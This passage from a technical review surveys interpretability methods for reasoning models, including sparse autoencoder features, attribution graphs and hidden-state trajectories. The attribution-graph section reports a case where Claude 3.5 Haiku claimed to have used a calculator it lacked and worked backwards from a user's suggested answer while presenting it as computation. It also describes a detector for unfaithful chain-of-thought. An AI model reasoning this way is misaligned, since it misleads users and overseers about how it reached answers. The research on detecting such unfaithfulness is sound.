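A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' average activations. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. Hᵢ is an entropy that equals 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature with a share of 2% near the words and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.015 if Hᵢ is 1, but only 0.0036 if Hᵢ is 0.3.

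They read the passages where each of the 200 highest-scoring features was active and judged that 46 of the features represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Then they steered the model with one of these 46 at a time, adding its direction at twice its maximum activation. On the MATH-500 benchmark, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by no more than two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

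The nine best features and one that shortened the reasoning were then tested more fully, with a majority vote over four answers. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of four problems. On MATH-500 the best result was 95.4%, compared with 93.2% without steering, but the features had been selected on that benchmark. Longer reasoning can't explain the AIME gain, because the steered traces were slightly shorter on average (12,000 tokens against 12,400). Another feature lengthened traces by 14% to 21% and gave smaller gains.

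To check whether these features come from reasoning training, Galichin and colleagues first trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text. They then continued training the SAE with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. They counted a feature as present in an SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any of that SAE's directions. None of the 46 features was present at the start, and 4% appeared after training on the base model with reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training.

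A simple detector for words such as "wait" should also appear when the base model processes those words, so this result is some evidence against that explanation. But the similarity test would miss the detector if fine-tuning had rotated its direction, a limitation Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing runs with and without reasoning

Researchers can also find reasoning features by comparing a model's hidden states when it reasons and when it does not. Cheng and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve competition problems in Thinking mode, where it reasoned as usual, and in NoThinking mode, where they kept its reasoning block empty so it wrote only a solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each mode at layer 13 and ranked the features by total activation.

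In Thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations on the easiest problems and all 100 on the hardest. It was active on trial calculations and phrases such as "let's see". In NoThinking mode, the leading feature accounted for 37 on the easiest problems and all 100 on the hardest, and was active mainly on LaTeX math code. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Thinking mode relies on a stable pathway, while NoThinking mode draws on different features as difficulty changes. But the two SAEs were trained on different data, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, so some of the contrast may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

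They then suppressed the three most active Thinking features, one at a time, while the model was reasoning. The model wrote 19 fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let me" per 1,000 tokens without feature 4416, but 34 more without feature 28634. In all three cases the output at least doubled in length, contained far less LaTeX and rarely or never ended with an answer in the required box. Cheng and colleagues infer that the same features support both reasoning and formatting. A simpler explanation is that removing the largest components of a hidden state disrupts the model's writing in general. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent link to reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

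Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, combined SAEs with activation patching. They gave two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One prompt contained only the question, and the other put three worked solutions before it. They encoded the layer-2 hidden state at the last token under each prompt and copied selected activations from the worked-solution run into the question-only run:

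z_patched = z_worked for the selected features, z_question for all others

They decoded the result, ran the rest of the model and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, copying the 20 features that differed most between the prompts usually raised that log-probability. With a larger dictionary, copying two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In Pythia-70M, the effects varied widely and were often negative.

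In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features, but their design allows other explanations. They trained a separate SAE for each type of prompt, so feature 17 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 17 in the other, and copying its activation may add an unrelated direction. Decoding also replaces the original hidden state with an approximation, which could change the output no matter which features they copied.

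The descriptions of the features were not very informative either. GPT-3.5 wrote one for each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. With the worked solutions, the average correlation between predicted and real activations in Pythia-2.8B was 0.056, compared with −0.013 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but both correlations were close to zero. The experiment also tests the effect of a prompt, not of a reasoning step, because the patch affects only the last token of the input.

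### SAEs trained on whole steps

Most SAEs train on the hidden state of every token, although researchers want to describe whole steps. In RISE, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues train an SAE only on the hidden state at the line break that ends each step. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they used 500 mathematics problems and only 2,048 features, arguing that reasoning behaviours are much less complex than language as a whole.

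The autoencoder is trained without labels, but naming its features requires them. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers identified the features most active on each type. They discarded features that responded to several behaviours and averaged the remaining reflection features into one direction, w. At the last token of each step, they then either removed the component of the state h along w or doubled it, which gives h + w(w·h).

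On AIME 2025, removing the component reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 73.6, and doubling it raised the number to 131.0. Stronger versions of the same changes gave 58.6 and 166.9. The direction also worked on other subjects. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, weakening the component lowered the count from 53.2 to 45.4, and strengthening it raised the count to 62.8.

Zhang and colleagues also searched the dictionary for features that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these features reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. Most of the lost reflection may have contributed little to the answers, or the model may still have done some checking without writing it down. Counts of written steps can't distinguish these possibilities.

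Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, went further and changed what the SAE has to rebuild. Their encoder is a small language model that starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. It reads the earlier steps and the current one, and a ReLU layer turns its last hidden state into sparse features z. The decoder, also a language model, receives the earlier steps and these features and has to write out the current step. The loss is

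L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tokenₜ | earlier steps, z, earlier tokens of this step) + λ Σ zᵢ

where T is the number of tokens in the step. Since the decoder can already see the earlier steps, the features only need to carry what is new. For step 4 of the pencil trace, they would not need to store 24 and 5, which the decoder can copy from step 3. They would need to convey that the result is 18, because a decoder that subtracted correctly would write 19.

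To test this separation, Yang and colleagues decoded a step's features after the earlier steps of a different problem. Three language models rated how independent the resulting text was of the original context, and their average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5, so the features contained little of that context.

They also compared their features with those of a token-level SAE. One comparison used only the features at a step's last token, and another used a transformer to combine the features of all the step's tokens. In each case, a three-layer neural network predicted properties of the step. Perplexity measures how poorly the network predicts the step's first token, so lower is better.

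| Features | Step correctness, GSM8K | Step correctness, MATH-500 | Error in step length, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple baseline) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Token-level, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 29.1 | 103.5 |
| Token-level, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step-level, from Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level, from Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

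The step-level features' biggest advantage is in predicting a step's length and first token. This advantage is close to guaranteed, because the decoder needs that information to write out the step. Correctness is a more independent test, and the step-level features predicted it better on GSM8K but slightly worse on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels.

Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that language models know at least partly whether a step is correct before they write it, because the encoder reads the finished step before producing any features. The encoder was also trained further to compress steps, so its features may differ from anything in the original model. The predictions are still useful. Weighting the votes among 16 sampled answers by these predictions gave accuracy 0.6 to 3.3 points higher than an ordinary majority vote, across two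 small models and three sets of school mathematics problems.

### Do the features detect reasoning or its vocabulary?

All these methods risk confusing reasoning with the words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself makes this mistake likely. They model a hidden state during reasoning as

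h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its size. Even if the dictionary contains all k directions, the sparsity penalty reduces every activation by λ/2 and sets the smallest ones to zero. The cue keeps an activation of a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. For the varying part, Ma and colleagues prove that

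E[squared length kept] ≤ b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the cue keeps an activation of 0.9. When the rest of the reasoning spreads over 100 directions, the SAE keeps on average at most 48% of that reasoning's squared length. With 900 directions, the limit falls to 0.3%. The cue therefore dominates the features more as the reasoning becomes more varied. A similar limit applies to TopK, which can use only k features (this k is different from the one in the theorem). Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments because it ignores how an SAE learns its dictionary.

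The experiments covered 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In each, the candidates were up to 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. A few of the tokens and short phrases that most activated each candidate were then inserted into 64-token pieces of web text. The effect size is Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation. The table gives four of the results with mathematical reasoning text.

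| Model and layer | Candidates with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Candidates with at least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, layer 22 | 63% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, layer 22 | 23% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% |

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidate features responded to the inserted tokens. With the additional models and ranking methods, the range is 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects, and Ma and colleagues used the strongest result from eight ways of inserting the tokens. So for many features, a few words raise activation somewhat but don't reproduce the response to real reasoning. The evidence that features are simple word detectors is much stronger in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2.

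A second test examined features that the inserted tokens had barely affected. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what a feature was detecting, then wrote counterexamples to the idea that it detected reasoning. These were non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text meant to leave it inactive. A non-reasoning text counted if it reached half the feature's maximum activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind. In the main configurations, Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

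One feature was active when a model planned an explanation in stages, and also on directions telling tourists what they first needed to do to reach a ruined temple. It became inactive when Gemini rewrote the planning as impersonal prose.

In a small steering study, Ma and colleagues amplified three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, and none improved accuracy on AIME 2024 or GPQA-Diamond. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but one feature cut accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These features clearly affect the model's output, but amplifying them at this strength does not help it reason.

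### How strict should the definition be?

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must respond reliably to reasoning and much less to other text. It must not respond to typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning. It must also stay stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

The steering results of Galichin and colleagues do not depend on these conditions. A feature could detect only the word "wait" and still change how a model reasons. Amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then recheck its work because that word is now in its context. Ma and colleagues accept that steering can work this way. The disagreement is over whether the feature represents reflection or only a word that tends to prompt it.

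The evidence favours caution about whether ReasonScore's features respond to anything deeper than particular words. ReasonScore selects features that are active near ten specific words, so the selection alone cannot settle this. However, Ma and colleagues did not test the 46 features directly. They used the same SAE but chose their candidates by comparing reasoning with web text. Their steering study also used a different model, so it does not contradict the gains on AIME.

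The strict definition also has problems. Directions to a temple contain no deduction, but they arrange actions to reach a goal, so a feature for planning might reasonably respond to them. Taken literally, the first condition could also exclude a feature for backtracking, because much reasoning contains no backtracking. It would help to know how the tests treat a feature that ought to pass, because the score of 0 out of 248 could partly reflect how easily a strong language model can find exceptions to any description.

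The results also concern single features. Ma and colleagues point out that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may respond to both a phrase and the reasoning behind it. Neither possibility would justify claiming that feature 4416 alone is the model's "reasoning monitor", as Cheng and colleagues describe it.

### Do step-level SAEs avoid the problem?

Ma and colleagues tested token-level SAEs, and some of their objections apply less directly to RISE. Its features can't simply detect the token "wait", because every state in its training data comes from a line break. But a line-break state can still carry information about the words before it and the word to come. When Zhang and colleagues steered the model towards greater certainty, fewer steps began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more began with numbers. The features may therefore control the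 next word, although a real reduction in reflection would have the same effect on the text.

Yang and colleagues' features must carry information about wording, since the decoder has to reproduce each step token by token. The researchers also used word patterns to predict when each feature would be active, and on GSM8K their predictions reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79%. They take this as a sign that each feature has a clear meaning, but a feature that word patterns predict this well may be detecting the patterns. Two case studies give some evidence that the features carry more than wording. Changing features that two solutions shared altered only the phrasing, while swapping features unique to each altered the order of operations.

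Zhang and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the true directions of reasoning behaviours if each hidden state combines only a few of them, the directions are sufficiently distinct and the noise is limited. This appears to contradict the theorem from Ma and colleagues, but both can be correct because Ma and colleagues assume that reasoning spreads over many directions, while Zhang and colleagues assume that it occupies a few at a time. Researchers could test which assumption fits RISE better by adding "wait" to steps that check nothing and rewriting genuine checks without the usual phrases. A feature for reflection should stay inactive on the steps with "wait" added and still activate on the rewritten checks.

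## Attribution graphs: tracing how a step was computed

An SAE lists the features active at a step, but not what activated them or how they affected the next word. An attribution graph estimates both for one output token, using weighted connections between nodes that represent the words of the prompt, the active features and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

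### From transcoder to replacement model

The main obstacle to tracing a computation is the MLP block. Its output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so no fixed number describes how much a feature before the block contributes to a feature after it. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the block's output from a few features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

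a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the true MLP output y_ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

L = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all the directions that feature i writes, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty puts little pressure on features that are already strongly active.

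The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP block produces a replacement model. For the research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence, but a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

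Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors, and the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They then hold these fixed and add the differences back in, so the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the construction guarantees it.

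### Edges, errors and pruning

With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's score before the threshold is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For an edge from feature s to a later feature or output t, the weight is

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

In this formula, a_s is the activation of s, d_(s,ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from the token and layer of s to those of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The sum covers every layer from s's layer to the one just before t's.

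Step 3 of the pencil trace gives a small example. Suppose features A and D from the earlier dictionary are transcoder features that together produce the hidden state (2,1,1). Suppose also that the next word is "24" and its score is the dot product of that state and the output direction (0,1,1).

| Feature | Activation | Direction | Weight to the output | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
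| D | 1.41 | (0,1,1)/√2 | 1.41 | 2 |

Feature A is more active than D but contributes nothing to the output, while D contributes the full score of 2. Removing D changes the state to (2,0,0) and the output score to 0. It also raises the score of the earlier probe, which had weights (1,−1,−1), from 0 to 2. The probe's probability that the step is correct therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.88, even though the model has lost the feature that led to its next word. A graph with the probe's score as its target would have predicted this, because A's edge to that score is 2 and D's is −2.

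The features in this example rebuild the state perfectly, which real transcoders don't do. With the shrunken activations of 1.9 and 1.31 from the SAE example, D would contribute 1.86 to the output, and the part of the state that the features miss would contribute the other 0.14. An error node stands for this missing part in an attribution graph. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a path back past it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the features behind Haiku's refusal.

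Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next stage is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Each power of M adds paths one edge longer, and a path's strength is the product of its edges. If "Texas" provides half the input to "say Austin", which provides 40% of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.2. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it.

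The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them have nearly the same role. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Researchers group such features by hand into supernodes. This makes the graph readable, but the grouping depends on their judgement about what each feature does and which differences matter.

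In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replaced this judgement with fixed rules. They ran the features of a Gemma-2-2B graph on a few related prompts and grouped them by the words on which they were most active. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

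Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the features for one city, state and capital and amplifying those for another. The model named the new capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps. Swapping random features from the same layers worked in 0.7% of cases, and swapping features chosen only for their high influence in the graph worked in 4.2%. Each swap was scored by the best result from several combinations and strengths, but this was also true for the random features. The grouping therefore captures something that influence alone does not. However, only 18.9% of swaps succeeded on questions about painters, and none of the four test sets involved a written chain of thought.

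### Testing a graph in the original model

Since the graph describes the local replacement model, researchers have to check it against the original model. They change a feature's activation, substitute the altered MLP outputs over a range of layers and run the rest of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention stays frozen, a direct edge and the experiment that tests it rely on the same linear weights. Some of these tests are therefore almost certain to succeed. For example, suppressing the "Texas" feature will almost automatically weaken the "say Austin" feature if the graph has an edge between them. A more informative test is whether the model then becomes less likely to write "Austin".

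Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore a better guide to effects over a few layers than to long chains of features.

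Ameisen and colleagues used less demanding tests in their case studies. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, often had to push activations to negative values instead of zero, and typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. These choices make a real effect easier to find, but the results provide little evidence about whether individual edge weights are accurate.

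The method freezes attention, and no such test can recover what this leaves out. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to features for the text after "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew 1945 was right. Further experiments found features for correct answers that played a crucial role, apparently by directing attention. This gap is serious for studying a chain of thought, because later steps use earlier ones through attention. A graph for step 4 of the pencil trace could show that the 24 from step 2 contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to 24 instead of 6.

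### Calculating, guessing and working backwards

The method is more informative when the computation of interest happens in the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the problem 36 + 59 and found parallel paths. One combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to produce a sum ending in 5, while others estimated the size of the sum. Together, the paths produced 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the "ends in 6" features, the model output 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and only the last digit changed. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91. In the pencil trace, the model wrote 18 instead of 19, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. If the model subtracts in a similar way, the path for the last digit would be the first one to check for the error.

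In 2025 Anthropic's researchers also used attribution graphs to compare three of Haiku's chains of thought. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph traced the answer through features for the square root of 64, as the written step implied. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded from this absence that the model was probably guessing, but they acknowledge that the method could have missed a calculation.

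The third chain of thought required the same cosine, but the prompt included an answer of 4 that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The attribution graph led from the suggested 4 and the 5 to 0.8, the value that would make the final answer 4. The model presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

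Two further tests support this interpretation. In the first, suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. In the second, the researchers changed the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same with the square-root problem, the model still reached the correct answer every time, despite some second-guessing. The second test is especially useful because it does not depend on the transcoder being accurate.

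The case studies demonstrate that a graph can distinguish a faithful step from an unfaithful one. They do not show how often it will succeed, because the researchers chose artificial examples and had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also did not show why the model used the hint at all, since that depends on attention.

### Comparing circuits with the written reasoning

One graph explains one token, and Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours for an experienced researcher to read one. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens would take years of full-time work. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated the comparison between graphs and text for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

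1. It selects a few tokens in each sentence. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions.
2. It traces a small attribution graph back from the last selected token, using only features at the selected tokens as sources. A neural network turns each graph into a vector.
3. It averages the hidden states of the sentence at layer 15 and passes the result through a small adaptor network. This second vector represents the written sentence.
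4. It links each sentence to the next one, and to later sentences with similar vectors. It does this once with the vectors from the graphs and once with the vectors from the written sentences.
5. It measures how poorly the two resulting networks match.

The mismatch score is a quantity called the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

s = min over π of Σ [α(Aᵢⱼ − A′ₖₗ)² + (1 − α)‖xᵢ − x′ₖ‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ

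The weights π pair written sentences with graphs to give the lowest score. The vectors x and x′ represent the sentences, A and A′ hold the strengths of the links between them, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of mismatch. Training on traces that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful lowers the scores of faithful traces and pushes those of unfaithful ones above a set margin. The method classifies whole traces, so it cannot identify which step was unfaithful.

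Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on four sets of questions. It had the highest F1 score on all of them, from 60.8% on logic questions to 79.7% on biomedical ones. A language model that judged only the text scored 59.4% and 69.2% on the same two sets. An earlier graph classifier, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, ran out of memory on both.

It is unclear from these results how much the graphs contribute. Unlike the text judge, CIE-Scorer was trained on human labels, which could account for some of its advantage. A probe trained with the same labels on the layer-15 hidden states would have been a fairer comparison, but Shen and colleagues do not report one. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of tokens. F1 on questions about common misconceptions fell from 71.5% to 57.3% when they selected tokens only by the model's uncertainty.

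A more serious problem is that annotators labelled reasoning by visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as an argument that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and could not observe the computation. A detector that reproduces their labels may have learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like to a reader, even if its inputs come from inside the model. The detector's performance also depended on the subject. When trained on one set of questions and tested on another, it sometimes did as well as one trained on the target set, but in most transfers to or from algebra problems, its F1 was less than half that of the detector trained on the target set.

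### When the active features change

An edge weight is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a very small change. Removing a feature is often a large change, and it can activate features that the graph does not include. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters. Li's graphs connect SAE features at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, whereas Anthropic's graphs use transcoder features. Most of Li's SAEs use the TopK rule.

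The pencil example illustrates the problem. In the SAE dictionary with k = 2, features A and D are active at step 3 and B is not. Suppose that removing a feature in an earlier layer changes the state from (2,1,1) to (2,1,0.3). D's score falls from 1.41 to 0.92, which is below B's score of 1, so B becomes active instead.

| Feature | Activation before | Prediction from the attribution graph | Actual activation after |
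|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0 |

The graph predicts D's score correctly but assumes that the same features stay active. To measure the resulting error, Li divides the length of the prediction error by the length of the true change. This ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. It is 0.78 for the prediction in the table.

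In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature's activation by 10%, instead of removing it, changed which features were active in only 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's proposed remedy is the margin graph. If p holds the features' scores, z their activations and Δp the predicted change in scores, the two predictions are

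attribution graph: z + PΔp

margin graph: TopK(p + Δp)

The matrix P keeps only the features that were active before the intervention. The margin graph instead predicts a new score for every feature and then applies the TopK rule again. In the pencil example, it would correctly predict that B replaces D. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the margin graph reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li removed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph had a larger error than the attribution graph (0.670 compared with 0.631).

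Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the attribution graph. The margin graph also did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

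The pencil example works the same way. With the output direction (0,1,1), the true output score after the intervention is 1.3. The attribution graph's activations are wrong but also give 1.3, because D points in the output direction. The correct activations, 2 for A and 1 for B, rebuild the state as (2,1,0) and give a score of only 1. The remaining 0.3 has moved into the SAE's reconstruction error. In Li's experiments, too, the change from features switching on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times the actual change in the model's state, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

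Li measured only TopK and ReLU, so the size of this problem in Anthropic's graphs, which use JumpReLU, is unknown. JumpReLU also has a threshold, so its features can jump from zero to a substantial activation. For the one pair of ReLU SAEs, the ordinary attribution graph had a median error of just 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their graphs, which normally omit inactive features even when the answer is explained by a feature being suppressed.

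### Does the same circuit recur?

A graph of one calculation does not show that the model always calculates that way. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. The units in their circuits were either attention heads and MLP blocks, or individual neurons within those blocks. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit contained every unit selected in at least half of the examples.

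When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When circuits were made of neurons, removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another task's, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of the units selected for each example. A researcher who finds the same MLP block in the graphs of many wrong steps should therefore check whether it also appears in the graphs of correct steps.

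The choice of attribution method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani compared two methods for scoring heads and blocks, and measured overlap as the share of all selected units that two circuits had in common. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when they came from the same method. Transcoder features may not avoid these problems, since Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not achieve both consistency and specificity either.

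Retraining the dictionary can also change a graph. Li reconstructed 85% of one SAE graph (measured by squared weights) from another when the SAEs differed only in their random starting points. The figure fell to 47% when the graph used for the reconstruction kept only its own active features. Most of the loss came from features whose scores were just below the TopK cutoff.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied reasoning steps with a known structure. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a standard version and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two versions appeared to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random,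 and it was also low when they compared connections instead of heads.

Their intervention results are more encouraging. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combined several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on the single-rule proofs. This suggests that they help the model combine rules, which is the kind of specific causal claim that circuit research aims to support.

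Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a review with researchers from five organisations, report that several groups have reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings on open models. They describe the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to study many related prompts to learn how it adds any two numbers. Transcoders may also break up patterns that are visible only across prompts. There is evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations of numbers. The training loss rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not for preserving the geometry of the hidden states.

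## Trajectory geometry: the shape of the path between steps

Researchers can also measure the geometry of hidden states without a dictionary of features. They treat the states as points on a path and calculate how far the path goes, how direct it is and how sharply it turns. These calculations need no labels or training. The results are harder to relate to reasoning, because they also depend on the trace's length and on which hidden states the researchers choose as points.

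### Paths across tokens, steps and layers

A path across tokens stays at one layer and follows the text. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) uses such paths, recording every tenth token. A path across steps also stays at one layer but has only one state per step, as in Sun and colleagues' work on Llama 3.1 8B. A path across layers stays at one token and follows its vector through successive layers.

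*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, using one state per conversation turn. In all six combinations of task and model compared, the path reversed direction more in failed runs than in successful ones.

Whether correct solutions show more or less movement can depend on which path is measured. On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct moved further between its last step and its answer when the solution was correct. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured the average movement from one token to the next in the same model on the same benchmark, and found that it tended to be larger when the solution was wrong (AUROC 0.39 for picking out correct solutions). Both findings can be true because the first concerns a single late move at the final layer and the second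 an average over all tokens and layers.

### Measuring a path

For a path through the points h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, the displacement from one point to the next is vₜ = hₜ₊₁ − hₜ. Three measures describe the whole path:

path length = Σ‖vₜ‖

net displacement = ‖hₙ − h₁‖

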